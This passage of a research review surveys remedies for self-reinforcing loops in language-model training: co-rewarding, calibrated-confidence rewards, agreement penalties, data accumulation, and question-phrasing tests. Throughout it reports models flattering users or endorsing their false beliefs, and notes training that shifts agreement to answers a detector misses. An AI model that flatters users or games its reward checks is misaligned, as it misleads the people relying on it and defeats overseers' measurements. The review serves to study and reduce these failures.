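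Adding models doesn't solve this. With the total number of samples fixed at 16, accuracy was 37.5% with two models, 37.6% with four and 37.2% with eight. This is partly because each of the eight models had only two samples per question. Models from different companies might disagree more usefully, although they too share many errors. Their weights would also be hard to merge, because merging generally requires models to have the same structure.

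### Co-rewarding

In *Co-rewarding*, published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to get a more independent signal from a single model. In one version of the method, a second model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question. The model in training answers both wordings, and its majority answer to each wording determines the rewards for its answers to the other. This penalises answers that depend on how the question is worded.

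In another version, the votes come from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step, the teacher's weights become

new teacher = a × old teacher + (1 − a) × current model

where a rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, half of the teacher's old weights remain after about 69 steps. At 0.9999, that takes about 6,900 steps, far longer than the training runs. The teacher therefore ends up almost fixed. This is similar to training on stored labels, which Shafayat and colleagues found much more stable than taking new votes. Letting the teacher change still helped. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, Qwen3-8B-Base's score on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 88.4%.

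One of their examples shows the kind of collapse they wanted to prevent. A model trained on its own majority votes had to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction. It correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

Rewording may not prevent this, because a model that answers 0 to every question will also answer 0 to the reworded ones. The rewording version stayed stable on one set of training problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k, the English part of the DAPO problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DAPO questions may be harder to reword in varied ways. The teacher version stayed stable on both sets. The teacher can still solve problems, so a model that starts answering 0 to everything earns little reward.

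The table shows the teacher version's results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO-14k.

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Co-rewarding with a teacher | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.8% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.8% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 24.6% |
| CRUX (computer code) | 54.8% | 61.6% | 67.1% | 63.8% |
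| MMLU-Pro (14 disciplines) | 52.9% | 55.7% | 59.8% | 60.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their method produced higher scores on GSM8K than training on right answers did. This is weak evidence that the model learned to reason, because a model that already solved 72% of the harder MATH-500 problems could probably solve far more of GSM8K than its starting score of 28% suggests. Much of the gain may have come from learning to present answers properly. Training on right answers was clearly better on the more difficult mathematics.

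The improvements extended to code and general knowledge, although the model had trained only on mathematics. But another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, a test of that skill, fell from 57.3% to 51.9% after training with the teacher version. It also fell to 53.1% after training with right answers, so mathematics training in general may be partly responsible.

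Neither version adds much information about which answer is correct. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably do so however someone words the question, and its teacher will give the same answer. So co-rewarding can prevent a collapse into nonsense while still entrenching an ordinary mistake.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A reward can also discourage a model from claiming more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer. They then subtract a Brier penalty from the usual right-or-wrong reward:

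reward = c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q²

The slope of the average reward with respect to the model's stated confidence, q, is 2 × (p − q), where p is its true chance of being right. The average reward therefore rises until q reaches p and then falls, so the model does best by stating p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

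For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.41 |

The ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.70 in every row.

The new reward doesn't encourage the model to choose worse answers that are easier to predict. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises with accuracy. Some other proper rules lack this advantage. If the reward were c plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0. Unlike the Brier penalty,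 which can't exceed 1, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues report that their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

The method still needs correct answers during training. If majority votes among the model's own answers replaced them, the model would learn to predict how often its answers agree. Once its answers to a question were unanimous, it would earn the highest reward by stating 100% confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Calibration also doesn't correct mistakes, though a user who sees "40% sure" has more reason to check.

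### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues address sycophancy by looking for the smallest change to RLHF that stops it from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Among models that agree with such beliefs no more often than the reference model, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary RLHF produces.

This condition limits only the total share of agreeing answers. The closest model therefore lowers that share but keeps the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers, and among the corrections, as they were after RLHF.

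A penalty on agreement has exactly this effect. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the total weight of agreeing answers by m₁ and that of corrections by m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the two groups' averages of e^(r/β). Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides that group's weight by e^(λ/β). The original balance returns when both groups grow by the same factor:

m₁ × e^(−λ/β) = m₀

which gives

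λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, RLHF reduces agreement by itself, and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction, so λ is 0.5 for any β. With this λ and β = 0.25, agreement stays at its original 30% instead of rising to 76%.

The penalty limits how often the model endorses the mistake, but not how persuasively it does so. In an earlier example, every correction scored 0.5, nine agreeing answers in ten scored 0, and the tenth scored 3 because it was especially charming. At β = 0.25, the penalty is about 1.92, which keeps agreement at 30%, no higher than before, but nearly all of that agreement now comes from the charming answers, up from a tenth.

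Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false beliefs. This penalty controls only the average across prompts. Suppose agreeing answers outscore corrections by 1 point on one prompt and score the same as corrections on another. With β = 1 and a penalty of 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 41% on the first prompt and falls from 30% to 21% on the second.

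### How a penalty could fail

Training with this penalty requires software that can detect when a user's belief is false and when an answer agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that training may exploit the software's errors.

Even a fairly good detector can fail under strong optimisation. Suppose it misses one in five agreeing answers in the example with a 0.5-point advantage. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 33%, compared with 41% without a penalty. At β = 0.1, it reaches 93%, compared with 98% without a penalty, because training shifts probability to the agreeing answers that the detector misses.

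Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had earlier run the closest test, which the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley announced in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect agreement, and subtracted its output from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy when software picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Training would be a harder test, because the model itself can change to avoid detection. Nobody has shown that the smallest possible penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

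### Correcting the preference data

Developers can instead change the comparisons the reward model learns from. Suppose people prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 62% of comparisons. To remove that advantage, a developer could add one comparison for every four human ones, always marking the answer that corrects the user as preferred. The agreeing answer would then be preferred in 0.62 × 4/5, or just under 50%, of all comparisons.

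Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested reward models on flattery, also retrained them on artificial pairs of answers in which the one with an undesirable feature was marked as worse. Across five such features, including flattery, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on a general benchmark held steady. The remaining disagreement is large, and a chatbot trained with the improved reward models may not flatter people less.

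The extra pairs also need to include cases where the user's belief is true and the response that agrees is marked as preferred. Otherwise a reward model could learn to favour disagreement in general, and the chatbot would start correcting users who were right.

### Whether users want the correction

Developers can also reduce sycophancy by giving a model instructions, without changing its training. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech study in which an instruction not to simply agree cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%, though only in simulated conversations. This effect was far larger than the one that the instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" had on models' preference for their own names.

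Lee also reports an experiment in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot validated their views liked it more, and were more willing to use it again, than people whose chatbot challenged them. But those who were challenged felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A popular chatbot with its default settings had much the same effect as the validating one. If developers penalise agreement in training but then choose between models by users' ratings, they may reject the less sycophantic model.

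## Changing the data, the questions and the checks

Developers can also weaken these loops without changing the training reward. They can keep human text in the training data, change how people and software question a model, and check whether confidence is growing faster than accuracy. Users and outside researchers can take some of these steps too.

### Adding generated text instead of replacing human text

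In the most severe experiments on model collapse, each model trained only on text generated by the previous model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the human text and all earlier generated text, and added each new batch to them. They report that collapse no longer occurred.

A small example shows why. Suppose 60 of 100 human answers say A and 40 say B. Each model learns the split in its data perfectly and samples 100 new answers. If every batch replaces the one before, the chance errors add up, and after 100 generations the share of A is typically about 39 points away from 60%. If every batch joins the pile, the first generated batch makes up half the data, the second a third, and the hundredth about 1%. The variance of the share of A is then roughly

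p × (1 − p) / n × (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …)

where p is 0.6 and n is 100. The sum in brackets never exceeds 0.645, so the typical error stays below 4 points however long the chain runs. By the hundredth generation the human answers are only about 1% of the pile. Most of the protection comes from the shrinking influence of each new batch.

A systematic lean doesn't average out like this. If every model adds 2 points of lean to what it learned, replacement produces 20 points after ten generations. Accumulation slows the growth but doesn't stop it, producing 4 points after ten generations and 8 after a hundred. It helps even less if the models always give the more likely answer, because the 60% share of A then becomes 80% after one batch and 96% after nine.

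Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated all their text by sampling and left other methods to future work. They also point out that researchers use "collapse" for at least four things, including error that grows without limit, output that narrows to a few kinds, and the amplification of a model's quirks. Their result concerns the first.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes later research in which regularly adding new human text also prevented collapse. New human text protects against a lean better than old text does, because it keeps moving the data back toward what people write. But it is hard to get, since developers can't easily tell it from generated text, and the people writing it may have picked up a model's views.

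### Accumulation and reweighting against a political lean

Wang, Cai and colleagues tested accumulation in the experiments where models grew more right-leaning as left-leaning users dropped out. With the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping all the earlier data slowed both the growth of the lean and the decline in writing quality, but it didn't return the lean to its starting level or match the results of training on human text. With Llama 2 7B under continued fine-tuning, accumulation improved the writing but did not reduce the lean, so a developer who judged the remedy by the quality of the text would have thought it worked. On the other preference task, which involved factual and creative answers, accumulation came close to the results with human data.

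They also designed a stronger remedy, reward-based reweighting. The "reward" here only selects training examples. The model writes several continuations of each article, and software scores them:

score = fluency + 3 × match

Fluency runs from 0 to 1. Match is +1 if the continuation is similar enough to the human article's actual continuation, and −1 if it isn't. The least fluent match therefore scores 3 and the most fluent mismatch scores −2, so any match scores higher than any mismatch.

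The method then takes extra examples from the group that is shrinking. By the last generation, 1,100 of the 5,000 prompts were left-leaning and 3,900 were right-leaning. To set the number of right-leaning examples, the published formula adds the number of left-leaning prompts to a quarter of the number of right-leaning prompts, which gives 1,100 + 975 = 2,075. The other 2,925 examples, or 58.5% of the training data, come from the left-leaning prompts, which make up 22% of all prompts.

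Reweighting reduced political bias more than the four other remedies in the comparison, which included accumulation and simpler ways of selecting text. For bias between factual and creative answers, it came second to accumulation. The paper's charts show these rankings clearly but give only a rough idea of how many points each method reduced bias or preserved quality by.

The match rule requires the human continuation of every article, and a developer who has those could train on them instead. Training on human continuations increased the lean much less than training on generated text did. A commercial service would rarely have human-written references for its users' requests.

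Someone also has to decide which lean counts as bias. The formula favours whichever group the developer labels as disadvantaged, so swapping the labels would push the model to the right. Treating a 50–50 split as unbiased is also a choice. Wang, Cai and colleagues warn that badly chosen rules could introduce a new bias.

### Asking a question instead of stating a view

For users, the simplest change is to ask a question rather than state a view. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty and point of view. They put all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two judge models rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while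 replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user wrote "I am convinced that".

The researchers then tried several remedies on the statements. The table converts the coefficients of their statistical model into odds.

| Remedy | Odds of a more sycophantic score fall by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 1.9 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | 2.6 |
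| One model rewrites the statement and another answers the question | 5.4 |

Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did.

These gains start from a low base, because the median score was only 1 out of 15. Some of the difference may also come from how sycophancy is defined, since a reply can't agree with a view the user never expressed. The same "yes" could count as sycophantic after a statement but not after a question. The judges, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, were also two of the three models tested. The researchers didn't test whether the rewriting reduces factual accuracy, and they caution that some users want reassurance.

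Phrasing a prompt as a question isn't enough on its own. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, and counted how often they answered yes. Parikh asked each model about both options, so that a preference for one would cancel out.

| Wording | Average share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| The same question after naming both options | 31% |
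| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |

A question that names only one option, such as "Should I go with Luna?", can favor a yes even though it sounds neutral. If models say yes 71% of the time to each of two rival options when asked separately, they must approve both at least 42% of the time. Naming both options in the same question makes this contradiction less likely.

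Newer models strongly resist "right?", which lowered agreement by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. They seem to be responding to that particular phrase rather than discounting the user's preference, because writing "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. This also explains why Dubois and colleagues could find more sycophancy towards confident users while Parikh found less agreement with "right?" than with "maybe?". A user who wants an independent answer should leave out the preference entirely but keep any relevant facts.

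### Hiding information from the model

Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion may not work once the model has read it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, first tested this kind of instruction with race and gender. They gave 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the answers with those the models gave when the text mentioned neither race nor gender.

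With the details present, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. Telling the model to ignore race and gender raised the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided if it hadn't known the details raised it to 9.24. These instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups, but they made individual decisions less like the blind ones. Some of the difference may reflect sensitivity to wording.

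Sycophancy fell sharply when the researchers gave only the edited text to a fresh copy of the model and then showed the copy's answer to the original model. The original usually followed that answer, but in a minority of cases it agreed with the user instead.

Models weren't reliable at doing this themselves. When GPT-4.1 was given a tool for consulting a fresh copy and told to ignore the details or imagine not knowing them, it used the tool in only 24% to 35% of cases, and it sometimes left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Software that always removes the information would be safer, but it requires an extra query and does harm if the information was relevant. A blind copy also keeps every error unrelated to the hidden information.

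### Collecting answers before discussion

The equivalent precaution for groups of models is to record each model's answer before it sees the others' answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct, then discuss their verdicts for three rounds. On the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time before discussion and 95.2% after one round, but accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

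Asking the models to look again, without showing them the others' verdicts, produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so most of the rise wasn't due to persuasion. Showing them the others' verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5%.

A developer with limited time could have used the lost disagreement to decide which verdicts to check. Across all 600 programs in the first round, the panel was right on 65% of the 4–3 splits and 86% of the rest. By the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one model's vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. This corrected the panel in 8 of 2,037 replacements before discussion and in none afterwards, because one vote can change only a 4–3 result. The eight corrections came from two programs, and the 291 programs were easier than average, so the loss of disagreement is much better established than the value of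 using test results as a vote.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) likewise reports that three rounds of debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more unanimous errors than reflection alone. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes earlier research in which debate and independent answering were about equally accurate once both used the same method to combine the answers. Developers should therefore run outside checks on the first answers, before the models reconsider or debate them. Discussion may still help when the models have different information, and independent answering doesn't correct errors they share.

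### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A user who asks for one answer usually gets the most typical one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose prompts such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that the most typical response to this request is a varied set of jokes.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompting method produces creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting does. Diversity here is one minus the average similarity between answers, as a percentage.

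| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced between 59% and 89% of the gain, and the probabilities added the rest. Human raters also found the answers with probabilities the most varied. Another model rated the writing from the basic version lower in quality, and the drop was larger for smaller models. Asking for reasoning first largely avoided this drop.

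*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit when it tested models on simple questions with many valid answers, asking for up to 100 answers. Adding probabilities reduced the share of valid answers found from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o and raised it from 92.4% to 93.8% for a small Llama model.

Variety also matters for the data loop. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 wrote one at a time lowered its accuracy from 40.7% to 34.5%. Training it instead on problems written with Verbalized Sampling raised its accuracy from 40.7% to 45.5%. Qwen3-32B supplied the solutions in both cases.

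Asking for probabilities can also recover minority opinions that sampling misses. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o to imitate people answering American opinion surveys. When they repeated a question 50 times with the same imagined person, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. When they pooled answers from 100 imagined people, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. When they asked the model directly for the distribution of opinion, the figure was 22%. The stated distribution was much closer to the survey but still far from accurate, and stated probabilities can carry the model's own biases. A list of alternatives also gives the user no new evidence about which one is right.

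### Signs that a loop is growing

A developer can watch for confidence that rises while accuracy stays flat on a held-out set of questions, which have known answers and are never used in training. Suppose average confidence goes from 72% to 84% over several rounds while accuracy goes from 70% to 71%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 13. With 500 questions, accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a slower feedback loop could go unnoticed for some time. The developer can also usefully track average confidence on the wrong answers separately, because confidence in right answers ought to rise.

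This check can't detect a growing bias on questions without right answers, such as the political shift in Llama 3.1 8B. An average can also hide problems the model used to solve sometimes and now never solves. If developers choose between versions by their scores on the held-out set, the set gradually stops being an independent check.

Less varied responses are another warning sign. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking the entropy of responses, the share of word sequences that don't repeat, and the spread of rewards. It recommends treating a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. *PRISM* (2026) explains that falling variety also stalls further training, because the model keeps getting feedback on versions of the same solution.

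But variety should sometimes fall. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that after preference training, for 40% to 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the sampled answers had essentially the same meaning. That is fine if the shared answer is correct. A model may also express one political opinion in a hundred different ways, and a count of word sequences would then show high variety even though the opinion never changed.

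The third sign is that a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change, which the Martingale Score measures within a line of reasoning. The same calculation could compare successive versions of a model, even without an answer key. Suppose the old version is calibrated and the new one has learned the truth. Of the claims the old version gave 80%, four in five rise by 20 points and one in five falls by 80, so the average change is zero. If training instead only pushed beliefs to the extremes, all the claims at 80% would rise by 20 points and all the claims at 20% would fall by 20, so the slope of the change against the starting belief would be 0.67.

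It has the same limitations as the Martingale Score, and some of its own. A model that was underconfident to begin with would show a positive slope after a legitimate correction. If training raised by 5 points the model's confidence in every claim that favours one party, the slope would be zero, so a developer would also need to look at the average change.

### What outsiders can check

Only a developer can control the mix of training data, compare internal versions of the model, or keep human text apart from generated text. A user can start a new conversation with memory turned off, name both options without stating a preference, and ask for several answers. If the answer changes when the user asks again and states the opposite opinion, the opinion probably caused the change.

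Outside researchers can run that comparison systematically. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether a customer was wrong not to tip when collecting food. The model answered no in 14 of 15 samples. After the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", it answered yes in 4 of 5. The comparison reveals an influence that may not appear in the model's written reasoning. It can't show which answer is right, and it misses any bias present in both versions of the question.

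Such tests are cheap. Parikh's costs about a dollar per model. Some developers also publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, so outsiders can see at which stage a habit begins. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, a user's stated preference raised agreement by 19 points before one stage of preference training and by 42 points after it. For most commercial models, outsiders see only the finished version. If the developer has trained a model on the wording of a published test, the model can pass and still defer to a user who phrases the request differently, so Parikh recommends new wordings for every release.
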